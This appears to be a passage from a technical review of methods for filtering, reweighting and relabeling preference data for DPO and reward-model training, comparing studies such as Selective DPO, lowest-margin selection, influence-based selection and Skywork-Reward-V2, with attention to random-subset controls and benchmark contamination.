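On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding the pairs with four or five votes against them lowered the score from 8.478 to 3.273. Adding the pairs that all six models had voted against, which should be the worst, then raised it to 6.318. Scores on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 follow the same pattern. The scorer didn't cause the drop on PKU-SafeRLHF, because GPT-4o and two additional reward models also rated the model that scored 3.273 well below the one that scored 8.478. An unstable training run would explain the pattern more easily than label quality does.

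The most serious omission, from both the main experiments and the appendix, is a random-deletion control. Removing pairs also shortens training. At 64 pairs per step, the full Anthropic-HH dataset gives about 2,500 DPO updates, and with 30% deleted it gives about 1,760. Without a model trained on a random subset of the same size, we can't tell how much of a gain comes from removing those particular pairs.

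Some results suggest that filtering can raise scores even when it doesn't target wrong labels. The two tagging methods keep less than 4% of Anthropic-HH and never check a label, yet their averages of 6.720 and 6.770 beat five of the eight methods that do check labels. Swapping the labels flagged by one of the predictability heuristics lowered the score on all four datasets, so most of those labels were probably right. Removing the flagged pairs still raised the score on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with Mistral 7B, the best random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests that random selection also does well when choosing which pairs to train on during online DPO, where the model keeps generating new responses.

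Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't measure how many errors a method misses or how many good pairs it removes. They propose a future benchmark in which people have verified some of the labels.

### Later tests

The closest later comparison of removal and swapping comes from a group at Google. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, look for pairs whose labels conflict with those of similar pairs:

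1. For each pair in Anthropic-HH, they find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. They measure the probability that a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, gives to the recorded label, first without help and then with one of the 15 pairs and its label as an example.
3. They flag pairs for which the examples change this probability unusually strongly in either direction, compared with the neighboring pairs.
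4. They match each flagged pair with the neighbor that most reduces the probability of its label, and ask Gemini 3.1 Pro whether either label is backwards.

Gemini confirmed errors 2.2 times as often among flagged pairs as among random ones. Song and colleagues then retrained with DPO after removing flagged pairs or correcting their labels, while protecting pairs with rare prompts from deletion. Both treatments raised the share of test pairs that the model ordered correctly by similar amounts: 0.5 to 0.6 points overall, and 3.1 to 3.5 points on test pairs whose labels the researchers had corrected. They report gains even when they skipped Gemini's check.

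Swapping labels did no worse than removing pairs, unlike in most of PrefCleanBench. One likely reason is that the method flags only 1% to 5% of a dataset, so it changes far fewer labels than a rule that swaps at least 10%. The outcomes measured also differ, and ordering test pairs correctly doesn't guarantee better responses.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* keeps pairs at full weight when their labels match the model's ranking and adjusts only the rest. When 10% to 30% of the labels were deliberately flipped, a model trained this way did better in comparisons than a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped data. Correcting every flipped label could only have matched the performance of the model trained on unflipped data, so some of the gain must come from something else, perhaps from reducing the influence of errors or hard pairs that were already in the data.

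Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, choose pairs by their effect on training instead of their margin. At each step, they compute each pair's gradient (the change it would make to the model) and drop the pairs whose gradient points against the batch average. They report consistent improvements with DPO and two reinforcement learning methods. However, the average includes the pair's own gradient, so a very large gradient can shift the average enough to keep the pair from being dropped, and mislabeled pairs tend to have large gradients under DPO. Comparing each pair with the average of the others fixes this, and worked better in most of their tests.

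Song and colleagues found that after 100 steps of DPO training on Anthropic-HH, 56.7% of the confirmed labeling errors opposed the model's update, but so did 37.0% of the clean pairs. A filter that dropped every opposing pair at that point would have missed over two fifths of the errors and removed more than a third of the clean pairs.

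## Experiments on hard but correct pairs

A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong or because the model can't yet tell why the label is right. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a hard pair with a correct label. The prompt asks for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012, with no commentary. The chosen response is a bare equation with the right total. The rejected response is a polite sentence with neatly placed commas, but it miscopies both numbers and gives a total about ten times too small. A model that can't add fifteen-digit numbers can judge the responses by little except their presentation, so it may well score the rejected one higher.

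A filter that deletes high-loss pairs would then delete this pair along with the mislabeled ones. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 pairs has 100 wrong labels and 200 hard but correct pairs, and these 300 pairs have the highest losses. Deleting them removes every error, but two thirds of the deleted pairs are correct, and the model may have had the most left to learn from those. Cheng and colleagues' theorem on complete separation avoids this problem only because it assumes there are no hard pairs.

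### Keeping the easiest half

Gao and colleagues accept that their filter deletes correct pairs and argue that it should. They claim that pairs beyond a model's ability make the model worse. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Have each model compute the loss of every pair in the half it didn't train on.
3. Repeat with two new splits, which gives six models and three out-of-fold losses per pair.
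4. Average the three losses, keep the 50% of pairs with the lowest averages, and train on them from easiest to hardest.

To check that this loss measures difficulty, they recorded when models learned each of 300 test pairs, defined as the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4. Across 40 runs with four models and different training subsets, the models learned the pairs in much the same order, and average loss correlated with average learning step at 0.92 to 0.93. Difficulty in this sense is stable, but models would also learn a mislabeled pair late in every run, so the check can't distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones.

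The main tests involved training two models on UltraFeedback and comparing their answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Training | Mistral 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, win rate | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
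| DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO after swapping suspect labels | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Some of this gain comes from longer answers, a tendency Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They took the DPO figures from an earlier paper, so differences in training may also contribute to the gain. Llama's win rate under Selective DPO was only 18.3% when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it updates only a small set of added weights.

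In a better-controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO on four models and used the same rate for the filtered data. Including UltraFeedback's hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points, this time with a reward model, ArmoRM, as the judge. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, by contrast, sorting alone accounted for most of the gain.

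### Testing for mislabeling

Gao and colleagues ran several tests to rule out the possibility that the hard half consisted mostly of wrong labels. If it did, Selective DPO would be an ordinary cleaning method.

Gao and colleagues swapped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in Argilla-dpo-mix-7k, a small, carefully curated dataset, and trained Mistral 7B on the result. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. But this shows only that most of the original labels on those pairs weren't backwards. If 30% had been wrong, swapping every label would have made 70% wrong. Hard pairs also did more damage in UltraFeedback, which Gao and colleagues say is known to contain mislabeled examples, than in the Argilla data, where wrong labels should be rarer.

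Swapping the UltraFeedback labels that ArmoRM disputed raised length-controlled win rates by less than a point. This small gain is also only weak evidence that the pairs weren't mislabeled, because swapping labels often failed in Yeh and Li's benchmark even where deleting the same pairs helped.

Gao and colleagues tested two other explanations for the drop on the Argilla data. To check whether a sudden shift to a different kind of data caused it, they mixed random pairs into every batch of the sorted run. To check whether the learning rate was responsible, they tried higher and lower values. None of these changes prevented the drop.

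The strongest evidence that ability matters comes from comparing models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues trained three Qwen 2.5 models on the Argilla data from easy to hard, with ten runs per size, and estimated where performance peaked.

| Model size | Share of pairs trained on at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3B | 64% |
| 7B | 71% |
| 14B | 81% |

A wrong label is wrong for every model, so mislabeling alone shouldn't make the best share of pairs to train on grow with model size. But each model ranked the pairs itself. A larger model may be better at telling hard pairs from wrong labels, which would place the wrong labels later in its ranking and let it train on more data before reaching them. Training the 3B model on the 14B model's ranking would help separate these explanations. Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model on a 3B model's ranking, and the 7B model did slightly worse than with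 its own ranking.

Their examples suggest that both explanations are partly right. Around the 60th percentile of loss in the Argilla data, the three pairs they show have correct labels but require skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the highest losses, some labels look wrong. One prompt asks whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text, with "Yes", "No" and "It's impossible to say" as options. The chosen response rambles excitedly about passports and never picks an option, while the rejected response is "Yes". A filter that deletes the highest-loss half of the data removes both kinds of pair.

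The cost shows up in math. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

Selective DPO scored lower than DPO on all four models. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% nearly doubled Mistral's score, to 28.6%. Mistral scored lower than it did with DPO partly because it often gave the right number in a conversational sentence that the scoring program didn't accept. Gao and colleagues attribute the rest of the drop to the deleted pairs, many of which involve math.

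### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend almost the opposite. They compute implicit margins with a public DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, which are the pairs a loss filter would delete first. They rank margins by signed value, so a pair with a margin of −5 comes before a near tie.

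Qi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a pair with a margin near zero changes the model more than one with a large positive margin, and that its outcome is more uncertain. This is true of near ties, but the argument assumes that margins aren't negative, and their selection rule allows negative margins. Djuhera and colleagues' reward model scored the rejected response above the chosen one in 20% to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs. If Qi and colleagues' scorer did so in even 10%, every UltraFeedback pair they selected would have a negative margin.

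They trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on the selected pairs, on a random 10% and on the full data, and tested them on RewardBench.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-margin 10% | Full data | Hard chat, random vs. lowest-margin | Reasoning, random vs. lowest-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.8% | 70.6% | 70.1% | 51.6% vs. 63.4% | 55.9% vs. 55.3% |
| Skywork-Reward | 71.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% | 64.3% vs. 77.9% | 63.4% vs. 61.4% |
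| UltraFeedback | 70.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 59.8% vs. 64.3% | 68.9% vs. 69.0% |
| RLHFlow | 73.9% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 69.4% vs. 71.0% | 75.6% vs. 69.9% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones overall on every dataset, but the gains were largest on hard chat questions, and reasoning didn't improve. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, training on low-loss pairs had the opposite effect when 40% of the labels were flipped. The set-ups differ, but the results suggest that models learn different things from low-loss and high-loss pairs, and an overall score may not show the difference.

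Length explains only part of the gain. On Skywork-Reward, training on the longest 10% of pairs gave 73.0%, between the random and lowest-margin scores.

Qi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows.

| Dataset | Random 10% | Lowest-margin 10% | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6% | 17.9% | 17.8% |
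| Skywork-Reward | 19.6% | 20.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 17.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.7% |

The advantage over random selection is about one point in each comparison. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 18% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so no single gap is strong evidence, although all four are in the same direction.

Qi and colleagues varied the share of SHP they kept, starting with the lowest-margin pairs. The reward model scored 62.8% with the lowest 5%, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, and between 69.8% and 71.1% with larger shares. Too little data probably does not explain the poor result at 5%, which is still about 19,000 pairs. The Skywork-Reward model reached 75.9% with fewer than 8,000. Wrong labels concentrated among the lowest-margin pairs would explain the result and would fit Gao and colleagues' examples. But there was no random 5% for comparison,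 and a single bad training run could also be responsible.

### Differences between the two studies

| | Selective DPO | Lowest-margin selection |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% on UltraFeedback | Hardest 10% |
| Scorer | Six models of the same type as the one being trained, none scoring its own training pairs | One public DPO-trained model |
| Datasets | UltraFeedback and Argilla-dpo-mix-7k | SHP, Skywork-Reward, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow |
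| Models trained | DPO models from 3B to 14B | 2B reward models and an 8B DPO model |
| Main comparison | Full data | A random 10% and full data |

Both studies used UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset can't explain the conflict. The choice of scorer doesn't seem enough to explain it either. Gao and colleagues found a similar order of difficulty across models from several families. Qi and colleagues repeated their selection on Skywork-Reward with two other scorers and got 74.9% and 75.0%, compared with 75.9% originally. *Less is More* also found that implicit margins from two Llama models of different sizes were strongly correlated. However, the public scorer may have already been trained on some of the pairs it judged, whereas Selective DPO rules out this overlap in its own scoring.

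The ability of the trained model may matter more. Gao and colleagues' models had learned to follow instructions from a single chat dataset, while the 8B model in the other study started from Tulu 3, whose instruction training covers a wider range of skills. A stronger starting model could be able to learn from hard pairs. That wouldn't explain why a 2B reward model also benefited, but Gao and colleagues limit their claim to DPO, where the model has to change how it writes as well as which answer it prefers.

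The fraction of pairs kept also matters. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts, because the model then sees only the simplest examples. The easiest 10% of pairs might therefore do worse than the hardest 10%, even if the easiest 50% does better than the full dataset. On every dataset, Qi and colleagues' method beats a baseline that they credit to Gao and colleagues, but this is weak evidence about the original method, Selective DPO. They limit the baseline to 10% of the data and describe it as selecting pairs with large margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Selective DPO works.

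Even so, the UltraFeedback results are hard to reconcile. If the hard half lowers a DPO model's score by 9 points, training on only the hardest tenth should give much worse results than training on the full data, yet the results matched. Training the same model separately on the easiest, hardest and a random 10% of UltraFeedback, and then on the corresponding halves, would show whether the disagreement comes from the pairs or from the training set-up.

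### Influence and the middle of the ranking

Loss is an indirect way to judge whether a pair is worth keeping. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate how training on each pair would change the model's loss on a separate validation set. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of pair $i$'s loss and $g_{\text{val}}$ the average gradient over the validation pairs. A small training step of size $\eta$ on pair $i$ changes the validation loss by about

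$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^{\top} g_i.$$

The product $g_{\text{val}}^{\top} g_i$ is the pair's influence. If it is positive, learning from the pair helps on the validation set. Because the gradients depend on the model's current parameters, the same pair can help one model and harm another.

In one experiment, two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, were trained on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The pairs were divided into thirds by influence, and training continued on each third separately. With the lowest third, the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin fell below zero. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, while the average margin kept growing, because the models had become extremely confident about a few pairs at the expense of many others. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily.

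Pairs with low implicit margins also tended to have low influence, which supports deleting the hardest pairs. But the highest third gave poor results, which is a reason not to keep only the easiest pairs.

Computing exact influence for 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours on the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that take five minutes in total. One is the implicit margin, and the other is how much lower the pair's loss is under a copy of the model trained on the validation set. They keep pairs in the middle range of both scores. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval against each model before DPO.

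| Model | Share kept | Full data | Random subset | Chosen by an external reward model | Middle of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 64% | 63.9% | 64.1% | 69.4% | 71.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64% | 67.1% | 64.0% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 52% | 66.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 56% | 73.5% | 76.6% | 80.6% | 85.2% |

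The middle pairs beat a random subset by 7 to 12 points, a much clearer advantage than lowest-margin selection had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair's quality depends on the model being trained. The table supports a weaker version of this claim, because pairs chosen by an external reward model, without any information about that model, also improved all five models. Tailoring the choice to the model added another 2 to 6 points.

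Llama 3.1 8B trained on only the deleted pairs still beat its starting point 61% of the time, which would be surprising if most of the labels were backwards. The validation pairs came from UltraFeedback too, so influence measures agreement with the same GPT-4 ratings that produced the training labels. A pair that corrected a systematic error in those ratings would have low influence, and this method would probably delete it.

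### Choosing how far apart the responses are

Researchers can also control difficulty when they create the pairs. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, had four models write 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked the lowest- and highest-scoring responses and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. They then trained each model with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven positions.

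Pairing a response scoring $\mu+2\sigma$ with one scoring $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. With these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Pairing $\mu+2\sigma$ with $\mu+\sigma$ gave only 34.6%. Training loss was lowest for the pairs with the widest gap, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. The loss barely fell when the two responses were very close in score.

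The exact position of the rejected response seems less important than avoiding the extreme. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the worst of five random responses as a practical substitute for the one at $\mu-2\sigma$. This also worked well, even though the worst of five is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean if scores are normally distributed.

These results don't transfer directly to filtering human labels. ArmoRM both scored the responses and chose the preferred one, so the label is most likely to be wrong when the scores are close. The poor result for close pairs could come from wrong labels as well as from difficulty.

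In another experiment, from 2024, the size of the required rating gap hardly mattered. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) studied a method that repeats three steps: the model writes several responses, GPT-4o rates them alongside one of its own, and the model trains with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least a set amount. Raising that minimum from 1 to 5 changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 2.4 points. Removing GPT-4o's own responses, or keeping only pairs in which they won, lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, so the source of the responses mattered more than the cutoff. Each setting was run only once, and GPT-4o also judged the win rates. Even the loosest filter required a rating gap of 1.

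### Why a random subset is the right control

Yeh and Li's benchmark had no random subset of the same size, so some of its gains could have come from shorter training.

Comparing selected pairs only with the full data can overstate or understate the benefit of selection. In Qi and colleagues' DPO experiment on Skywork-Reward, training on the selected pairs beat training on the full data by 2.4 points, but training on a random tenth beat it by 1.5, so most of the gain didn't depend on which pairs they kept. For Llama 3.1 8B in the influence study, random deletion lowered the score by 2.5 points, so comparing only with the full data understates the benefit of selection.

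*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares an active selection method with this control in an online version of DPO, where a model writes several responses to each prompt and a judge labels the pairs chosen for training. The active method picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins in either direction. The control picks pairs at random. With Qwen3 1.7B, the active method was never significantly better than the control, and it did worse with GPT-5-mini as the judge. It also took about 20 times as long per training cycle.

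Random selection's one weakness was that some runs collapsed when Gemma 2B was trained to give harmless answers. Average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, but hardly changed with active selection. Win rates didn't reflect such damage. With a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons despite losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks. A filter could therefore help by preventing bad runs, a benefit that only repeated training would show.

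The study covers one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It also doesn't test label cleaning, because the judge labels every pair afresh and there are no earlier labels to correct. Its results are still a reason to add a baseline trained on a random half of the data to the main Selective DPO comparison, which lacks one. Gao and colleagues' plots of win rates during training offer a rough substitute, since a model training in random order has trained on a random half of the data by the midpoint. But a model stopped halfway through a longer run isn't quite the same as one that has completed a run on half the data.

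## Relabeling millions of pairs with human checks

Only new human judgments can show whether the labels a filter rejects are wrong, since a random subset can show only whether the filter improves training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, July 2025), from a team at Skywork AI, describes a method that uses such judgments to clean preference data. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million and trained a series of reward models on the remaining pairs. Language models wrote the prompt, the responses or both in over 99% of the pairs.

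The method trains a scorer on a set of carefully verified human labels. Unlike an ensemble trained on the noisy dataset itself, this scorer can contradict labels that reflect habits the dataset's annotators share. PerpCorrect used about 50 trusted pairs, while the Skywork team spent nine months verifying pairs.

### Stage one: human labels and guided language models

Before anyone judges a pair, a language model describes the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a user would want, and how to decide between the two responses. In a check of 500 descriptions, people accepted the task type in 96% of cases and the objectivity rating in 87%.

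Annotators then refer to this description as they verify the label. They must check factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult chatbots but must make the final decision themselves. If they can't tell which response is better, they discard the pair.

Fewer than 20 people, including some of the paper's authors, did this work, together making 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week. Over nine months, that comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 judgments, which is less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs. Each judgment cost between 10 and 70 cents.

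The verified pairs form the "gold" set. A larger "silver" set has labels from language models. Starting from 80,000 pairs that the team had released earlier, the method repeats three steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on the silver set and keep the checkpoint that best predicts the gold labels.
2. Find gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unverified pool.
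3. For each retrieved pair, look up similar gold pairs and show them to several language models as examples. Combine the models' verdicts into a label and add the pair to the silver set.

If $p$ is the reward model's probability for a gold label, the number of similar pairs to retrieve is

$$k=\begin{cases}8 & \text{if } p\le 0.5,\\ \lceil 8(1-p)\rceil & \text{if } p>0.5.\end{cases}$$

A gold pair that the model gets wrong therefore brings in eight new pairs. A pair with a probability of 0.6 brings in four, and a pair with a probability of 0.9 brings in one. For example, if the model keeps choosing polished history answers with wrong dates, the next round will include more pairs of that kind.

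A high loss on a gold pair most likely means that the pair is hard, so the method can respond by collecting more pairs like it, whereas small-loss selection would drop the pairs that the model gets wrong.

To see how much the human examples help, Liu and colleagues relabeled the gold set in several ways and compared the results with the original gold labels.

| Source of the new labels | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
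|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with retrieved examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures don't prove that guided language models judge better than people. The gold labels came from annotators who used language models and followed guidelines that language models had drafted, so the comparison favors labels produced in a similar way.

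Human labels improved reward models more when annotators followed the full verification procedure. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained reward models on the results. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it to 71.4. Adding the descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Before this relabeling, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided human labels may not be a real improvement.

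### Stage two: keeping, judging again and swapping

Stage one covers fewer than a million pairs. Stage two handles the rest without people, using two reward models. The "best" model is the strongest checkpoint from stage one, trained on the silver set. The "gold" model is trained only on human-verified labels.

To limit how many pairs need a new judgment, a filter keeps any pair whose recorded label the best model gives a probability above 0.5. The language models judge the rest again, with similar human-labeled pairs as examples.

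A second filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models.

| Gold model supports the label | Best model supports it | Language models support it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Keep |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| Yes | No | No | Discard |
| No | Either | Either | Discard |

The paper doesn't fully explain how the two filters relate, but it reports that about 5 million pairs passed the second filter without needing descriptions or new labels.

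That leaves about 14 million discarded pairs. Liu and colleagues also swapped the labels of discarded pairs and added them to the training data for one experimental model, which has "40M" in its name. They left these pairs out of their main models.

By the break-even rule, this is a lenient standard for swapping. Swapping every pair with a probability below 0.5 is justified only when about half the labels are wrong, or when few pairs have probabilities between the error rate and 0.5.

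### How often people agreed with the decisions

Liu and colleagues checked the decisions by comparing random samples of kept and swapped pairs with human judgments. They did the same for filters based on two of their older reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Gemma 2 27B.

| Filter | People agreed with keeping | People agreed with swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Older Llama model | 69% | 57% |
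| Older Gemma model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from stage one | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models together | 86% | 92% |

These differences matter most for swapping. If the older Llama model swaps 100 labels, it corrects 57 and makes 43 wrong, a net gain of 14 correct labels. The best and gold models together correct 92 and make 8 wrong, a net gain of 84.

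The table also implies that the original labels were very noisy. People rejected 31% of the labels that the older Llama model kept and 57% of those it swapped, so the overall share of rejected labels must lie between these figures. If the two-model filter swaps 35% of pairs, in line with 14 million out of 40 million, its results imply an overall share of about 41%.

Swapping works unusually well on data with this many wrong labels. With 41% of labels wrong, the two-model filter would catch about 78% of the wrong labels and flag about 5% of the correct ones. If those rates stayed the same in a dataset with 10% wrong labels, only 64% of the filter's swaps would be right. Cleaner data may be one reason removal usually beat swapping in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

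Liu and colleagues don't report how many pairs people judged, who the judges were or whether they could see the filter's decision. Even with only 50 pairs per group, the gap between 57% and 92% would be too large to explain by chance. The gap between the gold model alone (88%) and the two models together (92%) is less certain, because chance could explain it even with 200 pairs per group.

If the judges were the people who had labeled the gold set, or followed the same guidelines, part of the gold model's lead could come from matching one team's standards, and a larger sample wouldn't correct for that. The gold model had learned to predict that team's decisions, whereas the older models had learned from other labels.

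*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of 1,331 pairs about legal questions, gives more detail about a similar check. A double-blind review of 5% of the pairs, or about 67, found around 80% agreement between people. That sample is small, but readers can work out the margin of error, about 10 points either way.

### Why combining the older models didn't help

Combining the two older models gave slightly worse results than using the Gemma model alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had trained both on the same 80,000 pairs. *AdaJudge* (2026) notes that the models also share a training objective and differ mainly in their base language model.

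If two models each judge 70% of pairs correctly and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 9%, so when they agree they are right 84% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair and are still right only 70% of the time. The older models' results look much more like the second case.

Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that one leading model, INF-ORM, was trained on a version of the same 80,000 pairs. Yeh and Li's committee came from the same leaderboard, so its six votes may not all be independent.

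The best and gold models learned from more varied labels, one set from language models and the other from people. The two models still aren't independent, because the language models imitated human examples and the gold labels determined which checkpoint was chosen as best. Using both models raised agreement by only 2 points on kept pairs and 4 on swapped pairs compared with the gold model alone. Most of the improvement over the older models came from training on verified labels.

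### Eight rounds with and without human guidance

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the human labels were necessary. They filtered the data from each round of stage one without any human-labeled examples, using only the best reward model and language-model judges. The table gives average benchmark scores for reward models trained on all the data collected up to each round.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
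|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus swapped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus swapped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, adding swapped pairs raised the score at every stage, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Without that guidance, adding them lowered the score in seven of nine comparisons, counting the starting data. The break-even rule predicts this pattern if human guidance makes the flags more accurate.

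For this comparison, Liu and colleagues report one score per cell and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so differences of half a point mean little. They also didn't continue the version without human guidance into stage two. That version's filter seems to have used the main method's reward model, which had already learned from human-guided labels, so a version with no human influence at all might have done worse.

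Better judges could narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues didn't have the resources to run the strongest reasoning models on all the data. Their language-model judges, combined and tested directly on seven benchmarks, averaged 86.0, about the same as the 85.8 of their best reward model trained without swapped pairs. Those judges included stronger models added late in the project. The 74.5 may therefore reflect the judges available during stage one as much as the need for people.

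More data without cleaning hardly helped. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs in stage two didn't improve on the reward model trained on the initial 80,000 pairs. Combining all the popular public datasets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, less than 2% of the curated data, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. This suggests that much of the benefit doesn't require millions of pairs.

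The choice of base model also made a large difference. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 85.8 and Qwen3 8B only 79.3, so curation can't be the only reason for the top score.

### Tests outside the company

Adding the swapped pairs raised the Llama model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025), the HelpSteer2 dataset's lead author, questioned results this good, noting that the Skywork team hadn't released its training pairs, so nobody else could check them for overlap with the benchmarks.

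He therefore looked for indirect evidence. Knowledge questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. He removed that instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. This shouldn't affect which response is correct.

| Model | Original questions | Instruction removed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with swapped pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 points |
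| Llama 3.1 8B, without swapped pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 points |

Three other Skywork models fell by 5.5 to 5.9 points. On the 154 questions, the model trained with swapped pairs got 21 fewer right after the change, while the model trained without them got 7 fewer right. The advantage of the model trained with swapped pairs on this part of the benchmark therefore seems to depend on a quirk of the format. Wang calls the test imperfect and says it doesn't prove contamination.

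Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt, and later searched for matches as short as five words. Wang objects that this kind of search can miss paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered answers.

He also criticized the paper for not showing that its reward models helped to train language models. A later version includes such a test. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks when trained with the new 8B reward model, compared with 34.4 when trained with the older Gemma reward model. For Qwen2.5 7B, the averages were 52.3 and 49.0. But these tests used the reward model trained without swapped pairs, so they don't measure the benefit of swapping. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the work under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, but acceptance doesn't normally mean that anyone has repeated the experiments.

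Other groups' results support some of the benchmark scores. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model identified only as "Skywork" had the best average on three reward-model benchmarks, at 90.3. That model scored 64.1% on questions about following precise instructions, compared with 81.9% for the paper's own method. On the same kind of question, Liu and colleagues report 66.2% for their new 8B model and under 43% for the older models, so the "Skywork" model was almost certainly from the new series.

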